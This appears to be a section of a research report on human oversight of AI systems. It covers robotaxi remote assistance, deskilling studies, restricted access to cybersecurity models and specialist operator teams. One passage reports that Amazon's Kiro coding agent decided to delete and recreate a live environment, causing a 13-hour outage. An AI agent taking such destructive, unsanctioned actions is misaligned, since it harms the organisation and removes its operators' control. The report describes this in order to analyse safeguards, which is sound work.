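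Tesla has data on both owners and its own engineering drivers, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. It reports that owners using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drove nearly 2 billion miles in 2025 and had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than people driving Teslas by hand with active safety features. The engineering drivers covered about 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collision that Tesla attributed to the system. They drove on different roads from the owners, and far too few miles to show that they were safer.

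Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather or time of day in the owners' figures. Owners choose when to switch the system on and may drive by hand when conditions are difficult. Their results therefore reflect both the software's ability and their own judgement about when to use it, and that judgement may be a real skill.

The IIHS data contain a small hint that trained drivers prevent some crashes. In the more serious crashes with a driver aboard, the automated car struck another vehicle or object in 4 of 53 cases (8%), compared with 11 of 64 (17%) with no driver aboard. This would fit with drivers often braking or steering away in time. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the first group includes several companies while the second is all Waymo. These figures are also shares of crashes, not crashes per mile, because companies don't have to report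 how far they drive with a person at the wheel. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report that distance, which would allow a fairer comparison.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote assistance is easier to examine through a single error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

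At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

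The software had made the right decision before it requested help, but the operator's answer reversed that decision. If the car had waited for the bus to leave, it would have obeyed the law. In this case, the operator's involvement led to a worse result than the AI would probably have achieved alone.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or described what the agent saw. The cars that passed between the Waymo and the bus may have briefly blocked the view, or the agent may have glanced at an image between two flashes of the bus's lights, but both explanations are guesses. An ordinary transmission delay is a less likely explanation, because the stop arms stayed out the whole time and would still have been visible in a picture a fraction of a second old.

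More knowledge of traffic law might not have helped either. The agent only had to say whether the signals were active, which almost any adult could do from a clear view. Training could still teach agents to watch for several seconds and to wait when the view is unclear. The design of the question matters at least as much as training. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm every "no", because a mistaken "no" could kill a child, while a mistaken "yes" would only delay the passenger briefly.

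Markey's office reports that every company claimed its software would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The software can reject bad advice that the car's sensors clearly contradict, such as a remote worker's instruction to drive into a wall. But the car usually requests help because its software has low confidence in what to do, and then the software has less basis for recognising a wrong answer.

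Waymo had already issued a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 cars after similar incidents with school buses. Austin's school district reported another case two days after this one.

### Three crashes under teleoperators

When Tesla's remote staff take control, they can cause a collision directly. Electrek found three such crashes in Tesla's federal reports:

| Date | Why the car needed help | What the teleoperator hit | Speed |
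|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | The safety monitor asked for navigational help | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | The car was stuck on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

The crash reports don't show how risky teleoperation is. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, but the reports cover only crashes. Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its staff take over, so the three crashes might come from ten interventions or ten thousand.

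These cases are more useful as examples of what a remote driver can miss. In the first two, a monitor in the car could see the surroundings directly, but the person controlling the car had to rely on its cameras. At 8 mph, a car moves almost 12 feet in a second, so it could cover most of the distance to a fence during a short delay and an ordinary reaction time.

Ordinary driving experience doesn't prepare someone to drive remotely, because the view is different and the driver can't feel the car tilt or its wheels touch a kerb. Practice with the cameras might have helped in the first two crashes. Tesla could also have had the monitor call out obstacles, or given that person proper controls. Neither measure would necessarily have revealed the stump, although someone standing outside the car might have found it.

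A lower speed limit mainly makes mistakes less harmful. A car at 8 mph has 16 times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 2 mph, and the crash into the stump caused only minor damage. The 2 mph limit on Waymo's unused recovery tool is therefore sensible, but the Houston crash shows that it wouldn't prevent every collision.

### Who the remote staff are

Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. None would disclose how often these employees step in. May Mobility, a shuttle company, argued that such figures change quickly and would be misleading because companies count differently. That is a reasonable objection to ranking the companies, but it doesn't rule out regulators tracking each company's figures over time.

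Waymo was the only company with remote assistance staff overseas. Half of its agents work abroad, including in the Philippines. Those agents need a local driving licence but not an American one, which Markey's office considers an unprecedented safety risk. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and checks every agent's driving history. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented that error, but one case isn't enough to tell whether agents abroad make more mistakes or fewer.

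The companies also reported very different delays in communication:

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 milliseconds | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |
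| Aurora | Not provided | Not provided |
| Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

There is no federal limit on the delay in a robotaxi's remote connection. A quarter of a second probably matters little when a remote worker is advising a stationary car. It matters much more when the worker is driving. Tesla lets its remote staff drive but gave no figure for its delay.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave the fullest public account of training. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes coursework, shadowing, supervised practice and skill assessments. Applicants need an American licence, at least five years of driving history and a clean record. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

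Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks, fatigue training and limits on personal devices. Answering occasional questions is less monotonous than watching a quiet display. But a remote assistant who has answered many routine questions could still become careless, as Anthropic's testers did when approving a coding agent's commands.

Aurora describes how it selects and trains its specialists and says it measures their performance, but it has published no results, so employers can't tell whether the training reduces errors. A simple test would be to insert recorded scenes with known answers into an ordinary shift and see how often specialists get them right, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

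### How much each safeguard contributes

Waymo's staffing limits how much of its safety record can come from remote assistance. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars providing over 400,000 rides a week. That is roughly 34 rides per agent per hour, so even agents who were never idle would have an average of less than two minutes for each ride.

Remote assistants also can't react quickly enough to prevent most collisions in moving traffic. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, though that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. Remote assistants could hardly have contributed to this result, because the software is responsible for keeping a safe distance and braking in time. Most of the low crash rate on city streets is therefore probably due to the driving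 system.

Brief help can still matter a lot, as a one-word answer did in Austin. The crash rate largely doesn't reflect the staff's work, because they mostly get stopped cars moving safely and legally. Nobody outside the companies can say how many accidents the staff prevent, or how many dangerous situations they create, without knowing the number of requests and the error rate.

Waymo's record also partly reflects the limits on where its cars run. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. In the IIHS comparison, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo's cars drove more on slow streets, where crashes are usually less severe. Waymo's own comparison adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive and still finds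 a large advantage, so easier roads are unlikely to explain most of that advantage. But neither analysis tests freeways or includes much driving in snow.

A robotaxi company can change these limits for its whole fleet at once. When Waymo stopped freeway rides, it didn't need thousands of owners to recognise the danger and change their habits. This central control may be a greater advantage of a specialist team than any one employee's reactions. Waymo has also kept trained people in the cars it still tests on freeways. How often they have to take over would show what a monitor adds on roads the software does not yet handle well.

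## Whether using AI wears away expert skill

A person monitoring a self-driving car that almost never needs help gets little practice at taking over. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators in 1983, and doctors or programmers who rely on AI could lose skill in the same way. The gap between expert and novice operators would then close because the experts got worse. It could also widen later if novices who use AI miss the practice that used to turn them into experts.

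### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse, comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on the screen during the procedure. It was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

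The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they examined without AI afterward. The uncertainty range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

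Other things changed that winter besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The reason for an examination affects the odds of finding an adenoma, but it was unknown for 37% of patients.

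Detection was also fairly low when the AI was on, at 25.3%. AI seemed to add about 3 percentage points compared with unassisted procedures in the same months, but the doctors had done at least as well without it in the autumn. This could be because they had become less careful in every procedure, or because they were rushed or had healthier patients.

About two-thirds of the drop came from the five women among the 19 doctors. The women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The women may have had more skill to lose, or their autumn results may have been unusually good. Advanced adenomas are the ones most likely to become cancer, and the number found per patient did not change.

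### Two studies that found no lasting loss

The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since looked for it and not found it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

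| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, their later results without AI were no better than their earlier ones. AI widened the lead that the inexperienced doctors already had over the experienced ones. They may have started ahead because they took slightly longer or overestimated the size of polyps.

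Both studies may be right. The doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, whereas those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, fading once the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show a decline in finding the smallest ones.

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish result, because its doctors also worked both with and without AI during the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital where half the examination rooms had the AI tool. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. Doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some deskilling. Even so, the Polish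 result now looks more like a warning worth testing again than an established effect.

### Programmers learning a new library

Novices have no expert skill to lose, but using AI may keep them from acquiring it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers were asked to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, now an old model, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

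Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper gives a slightly smaller difference of 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, which an operator has to do when an agent's code is wrong. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them unaided, which was probably good practice.

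The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. An experienced programmer is still a novice with an unfamiliar library. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so general skill evidently didn't prevent people from learning less.

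Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
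| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The seven who asked only about concepts learned about as much as people without AI and were no slower. But these groups are very small, and the participants chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning.

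The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show what anyone remembered a month later. A coding agent might harm learning more than this chat assistant, because its users need to think even less about the code. Shen and Tamkin expect this but did not test it. *(Im)Paired Programming* reports that students who used an agent were worse at recognising their own code, which is consistent with that expectation.

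### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

People also can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer support study, has looked for signs of this in records from the US payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025 and updated a year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could help with.

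Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable shortfall.

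The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. It was mostly in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment, especially of experienced workers, was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to support their own work.

The economists call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. The graduate job market may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is also good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so the adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect.

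The payroll figures may also overstate the national gap. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in a large government survey, where it could have been due to chance. The ADP clients in the sample tend to be larger firms, and young people may have found work at smaller or newer ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed occupations, which had boomed during the pandemic, were back to roughly their old relative position by November 2022 and then kept falling behind for more than three years. A return to normal can't explain that later decline, which is evidence against another objection, that the trend began too early. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates made almost no difference.

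Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked at job advertisements instead, in Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026). Advertisements for occupations exposed to AI had fallen relative to others, but the Miami Herald quotes the economists as saying the divergence began before ChatGPT's release. They concluded that the advertisements showed little sign of a distinct fall in demand for workers due to AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll data, because a company can advertise as many jobs as before and fill them with older applicants.

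Other research from the New York Fed attributes 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. Managers find it harder to train and mentor newcomers remotely, so they may prefer people who need less help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most of their gap remained after they adjusted for remote work. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo offers a simpler explanation in Fortune (2026), which is that companies are neither hiring nor firing much, and this is hardest on people looking for their first job.

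South Korean figures show a similar split by age. *신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가* (Lee, 2026), an article on whether AI or the economy is behind the fall in entry-level hiring, cites the Bank of Korea's count of 285,000 youth jobs lost between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 94% of these losses, while people in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries. Part of this split probably reflects an ageing population.

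The American gap has kept growing through 2026, which makes it less likely to be a temporary effect of the pandemic. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but how much is unknown.

### Would fewer juniors mean fewer experts?

Payroll records don't measure skill, so they can't show that a shortage of experts is coming. If a profession hires 100 beginners a year and 30 stay long enough to become experts, it could hire only 80 and still produce 30 experts as long as the share who stay rises to 37.5%. This is plausible because young workers in jobs exposed to AI have been leaving their employers less often since 2022.

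Companies may also need fewer experts as models improve, or may train beginners faster with AI's help. The customer support workers who followed their tool closely seemed to learn from it. But beginners who get jobs may learn less if they delegate everything, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants did. The number of experts could then fall even if hiring recovered.

Any shortage of experts would take years to appear. A 23-year-old whom a company would have hired in 2023 might not have become an expert until the 2030s, and training a replacement then would take another decade. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Employers seem to want more of the knowledge that beginners can acquire only by doing the job.

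### Remedies with some evidence behind them

The easiest remedy is to ask AI for explanations instead of answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of experiments, describes one with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised their scores on a later unaided test modestly, by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In other trials, with 1,222 people in total, AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

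These results show that AI doesn't always damage learning, but they don't prove that telling people to ask for explanations would work, because participants again chose how to use the tool.

Changing the tool is easier to test, since researchers can assign people to different versions. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that users of a learning environment built around AI agents gained more knowledge than users of an ordinary assistant, by 0.56 standard deviations. The environment's advantage over an assistant told to act as a teacher was smaller (0.34) and could be due to chance. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by just telling an ordinary assistant to teach. Both comparisons measured learning immediately afterward, so the benefit may not last.

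Practice with planted mistakes is also promising. Programmers in the silent defect experiment fixed more defects after one round of feedback, although nobody checked whether the improvement lasted.

There is less evidence on how to preserve skills experts already have. Bainbridge's suggestion of regular hands-on work is sensible, but none of these experiments tested it on experienced professionals. The Norwegian doctors' results were steady after they stopped using AI, which could mean that they recovered quickly or that they never lost any skill. Making people reason before they see the AI's answer might also keep them in practice. Everett and colleagues tried that order with physicians, but measured the accuracy of their answers, not their later skill.

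A company that schedules practice without AI would also have to make sure that employees don't use it. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25–35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

### Why experts can become more valuable as the gap shrinks

An employer who sees only work done with AI can't tell whether novices have improved or experts have declined. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people performed better with AI than they later did without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without AI, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, but an employer would face the same uncertainty. Periodically testing novices and experts without AI would show which group had changed.

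Even if nobody loses skill, a smaller operator gap doesn't make experts less valuable. Their value also depends on how many of them there are and how often someone needs them. Suppose a hospital has 30 specialists and 300 cases a month that only a specialist can handle, or 10 each. A better AI system then lets junior doctors handle half of those cases, which narrows the gap. If the number of specialists has meanwhile fallen to 10, the remaining 150 cases come to 15 each.

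The remaining cases may also be the ones the AI gets wrong. In the mammography experiment with simulated advice, experience helped most when the advice was wrong. A hospital with too few specialists could have better average results than before and still miss more of the AI's mistakes.

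## Reserving risky AI deployments for specialist teams

An organisation with few specialists in operating AI agents could reserve them for the riskiest deployments and let anyone handle the routine ones. A deployment here means an occasion on which somebody puts an agent or its work to real use. AI companies, employers and lawmakers have already begun to restrict who may operate AI, though not all for the same reason.

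### Vetted access to cybersecurity models

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it did not plan to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker could use the same ability to break into those systems. Anthropic therefore gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had comparable models.

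Organisations now have to apply. The current terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which date from October 2026, set out three tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
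| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Successful applicants get fewer restrictions, not a more capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Mythos is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Anthropic therefore reserves certain uses for specialists and leaves ordinary coding open to everyone.

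OpenAI has a similar system, which began as *Trusted Access for Cyber* and is now part of Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Under OpenAI's current terms, individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers advanced security tests on systems they have permission to attack. Organisations with Red still need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released in November 2026. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of customers because of concerns that attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful.

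Neither company's terms include a test of how well an applicant directs a model. An individual who wants Anthropic's Defense Access has to prove their identity and describe their security work. A security testing firm that wants Red Team Access can offer a recent credit for finding a publicly listed flaw, and has to confirm that it runs background checks. Meeting these requirements is reasonable evidence that applicants do security work for a living, so many of them probably have the relevant domain expertise. It is little evidence that they would notice a silent defect in an agent's work.

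### Senior approval inside a company

A company can also let everyone use an agent but require a more experienced colleague to approve the result. The best-known report of such a rule concerns Amazon. In March 2026, after outages that stopped some customers from checking out, the Financial Times quoted internal emails from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. The newspaper reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false.

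Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that internal documents seen by CNBC mention "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. This could mean extra checks for everyone who changes a critical system, so it doesn't show whether Amazon ever planned a special rule for juniors.

Amazon says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer could have prevented the outage by recognising that the advice was out of date. But job title is only a rough guide to who knows the task, because a senior engineer from another team might have trusted the same advice, while a junior engineer who had worked on the system that week might have known better.

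Amazon does confirm a different rule, "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires a colleague to review access to live systems. It introduced the rule after a system at Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business, was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* describes the newspaper's account, in which engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon attributes the interruption to misconfigured access controls, which it says could cause trouble with any developer tool.

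Peer review adds a second person without requiring that person to be more skilled. How much this helps depends on whether the two people check different things. Programmers in the silent defect experiment caught 39% of the defects. Two of them checking independently would catch about 63% (1 − 0.61²). If both just reran the example supplied with the task, the second would find almost no further defects. Correct access controls, by contrast, would stop an agent from deleting a live system no matter who had given it the task.

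### Legal duties of competence

European Union law requires competent operators for some AI systems, although the duty does not apply yet. The EU AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires a system's provider to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

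These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) and postponed the part of the Act that contains both articles. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers.

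The Act does not say how much competence is necessary or require an exam, and an employer could comply by training existing staff instead of creating a central team. It also covers only some risky uses. Letting a beginner direct a coding agent on a company's billing system would usually fall outside the high-risk category, even if a mistake could overcharge thousands of customers.

The reference to automation bias is sensible, because the mammography experiment with simulated advice showed that knowledge alone doesn't protect an overseer from it. An employer could use the delay to test its overseers on planted errors, which would be much better evidence of their competence than certificates or years of service.

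### Mistakes and misuse are different problems

Whoever controls access needs to judge an operator's skill in order to prevent mistakes, and their intent in order to prevent misuse. A well-meaning beginner might make mistakes, while a criminal with fifteen years' experience in computer security might misuse the agent. Training would reduce the risk from the beginner but increase the risk from the criminal.

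Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their cybersecurity models mainly to prevent misuse, and deal with mistakes partly by other means. For example, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should help an honest tester whose agent might otherwise enter someone else's system, but a dishonest tester could still set a harmful scope.

A trial in a biology laboratory shows why evidence about one problem doesn't settle the other. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks working, without instruction, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use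 leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI may have helped a little, since people with it got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (uncertainty range 0.74 to 2.62).

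AI did not turn many beginners into competent virologists in two months, which is mildly reassuring about misuse. But this evidence is about models from mid-2025, which are far behind current ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is less reassuring. It tested novices on computer-based biology problems, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. AI may therefore supply knowledge much faster than practical lab skills.

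Neither result shows whether novices are safe operators in honest work. Hong and colleagues did not measure harmful mistakes and had no group of experts using the same models. Someone who fails a task may have caused an accident or only got stuck.

The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and Hong and colleagues suspect that novices lacked the knowledge to recognise wrong answers. That lack of knowledge lets errors through in a hospital or a company, but it is a safeguard when somebody is trying to make a weapon.

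If beginners get nearly the same results as experts, there is less reason to reserve a model for specialist teams to prevent mistakes, but more reason to do so to prevent deliberate misuse. Cybersecurity may already have reached this point. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview needed no human steering to find nearly all of the flaws it discovered, and that finding and exploiting flaws now takes far less expertise. Anthropic restricted the model because unskilled attackers might succeed with it. A hospital restricting a diagnostic system would instead be worried about mistakes by unskilled doctors.

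### How many mistakes would a central team prevent?

Suppose that an organisation has 1,000 deployments a year, and that novices cause a serious error in 3% of the deployments they handle and specialists in 1% (these rates are invented). There would be 30 serious errors a year if novices handled everything and 10 if a specialist team did, so the team would prevent 20.

Now suppose that the organisation adds automated checks that stop 90% of serious errors, whoever is operating:

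| | Errors with novices | Errors with specialists | Prevented by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated checks | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Checks that stop 90% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The checks alone prevent 27 errors, more than the team does alone. Specialists still make a third as many errors as novices, but there are so few left that the team now prevents only two a year. In general, with *N* deployments, error rates of *p* for novices and *q* for specialists, and checks that stop a share *c* of errors, the team prevents

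*N*(*p* − *q*)(1 − *c*).

The checks don't reduce the delay caused by the specialist team. If every deployment waits two days for a specialist, the waits add up to 2,000 days a year. The team prevents one error for every 100 days of waiting without the checks, and one for every 1,000 days with them. A delay of 1,000 days might be justified to prevent a death, but not to prevent a wrong invoice.

The organisation can reduce the delay per error prevented by sending only the risky deployments to the team. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 deployments cause half of the serious errors, and that specialists have the same advantage on them. Reserving only these 100 would prevent half as many errors as reserving all 1,000, with a tenth of the delay. With checks in place, that is 200 days of waiting per error prevented instead of 1,000. But someone has to identify the risky deployments in advance, and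 the Boston consultants could not tell by looking at a task whether it was beyond GPT-4.

The assumption that checks work equally well for novices and specialists is also doubtful. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a test, so 90% is plausible, but those commands looked dangerous, unlike a missing refund. Suppose that checks stop every error that matches a known pattern and none that takes knowledge of the subject to recognise. If half of the novices' 30 errors match a known pattern, 15 remain. If 8 of the specialists' 10 do, only 2 remain, and the specialist team still prevents 13 errors a year. But if the specialists' whole advantage lies in avoiding errors that match a known pattern, the team prevents nothing that the checks don't already stop.

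An organisation can find out which case it is in by recording which errors got past its checks and asking whether a specialist would have caught them.

### When the team itself makes the mistake

A central team usually works from shared procedures, which make its results more consistent but can also spread a single error to every deployment. Suppose the team's standard set-up lets every agent overwrite the organisation's backups, and the automated checks don't flag this. If nobody notices for a year, all 1,000 deployments will have the same serious error.

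Even if such a flaw is unlikely, it can outweigh the team's benefits. With automated checks, the team prevents two errors a year. A flaw that affects 1,000 deployments cancels that benefit, on average, if its chance of occurring is about 1 in 500 each year. Without the checks, the team prevents 20 errors a year, and the break-even chance is about 1 in 50. Three separate errors are also easier to recover from than a thousand at once, especially if all thousand damage the backups.

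The team handles about four deployments per working day, so if it discovers the flaw after a week, only about 20 are affected, and the break-even chance with checks rises to about one in ten. The team could therefore try each new procedure on a few deployments and have an outsider inspect the results before adopting it everywhere. It can also correct a flaw centrally, much as Waymo stopped freeway rides across its whole fleet.

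Separate operators can still make the same errors, because they may all use the same model, copy the same instructions from a colleague or rely on the same outdated wiki. An organisation with 300 independent operators may also take longer to discover a shared mistake, because each person sees only a few cases.

### Does the team know the task?

The calculation also assumes that specialists are better at everything, but critics of central teams can reasonably object that expertise depends on the task. A team of AI specialists asked to handle both a payroll problem and a hospital rota could struggle with either as much as IG's technologists did with marketing.

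Suppose the specialist team causes serious errors in 1% of the tasks it understands and 4% of those it doesn't. If it doesn't understand two-thirds of its tasks, its overall rate is 3%, the same as the novices'. The team could even do worse than the novices, since an accountant who is new to agents may be an expert in the accounts. An organisation that replaced the accountant with an AI specialist would then remove the person most likely to notice a wrong total.

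A better arrangement is for the specialist team to work with local experts. An accountant, for example, would define what a correct result looks like and supply awkward cases to test. The specialists would decide what the agent can access, run it and make sure somebody can undo its changes. Neither side would have to learn the other's job, and each would check for the errors it is best placed to recognise.

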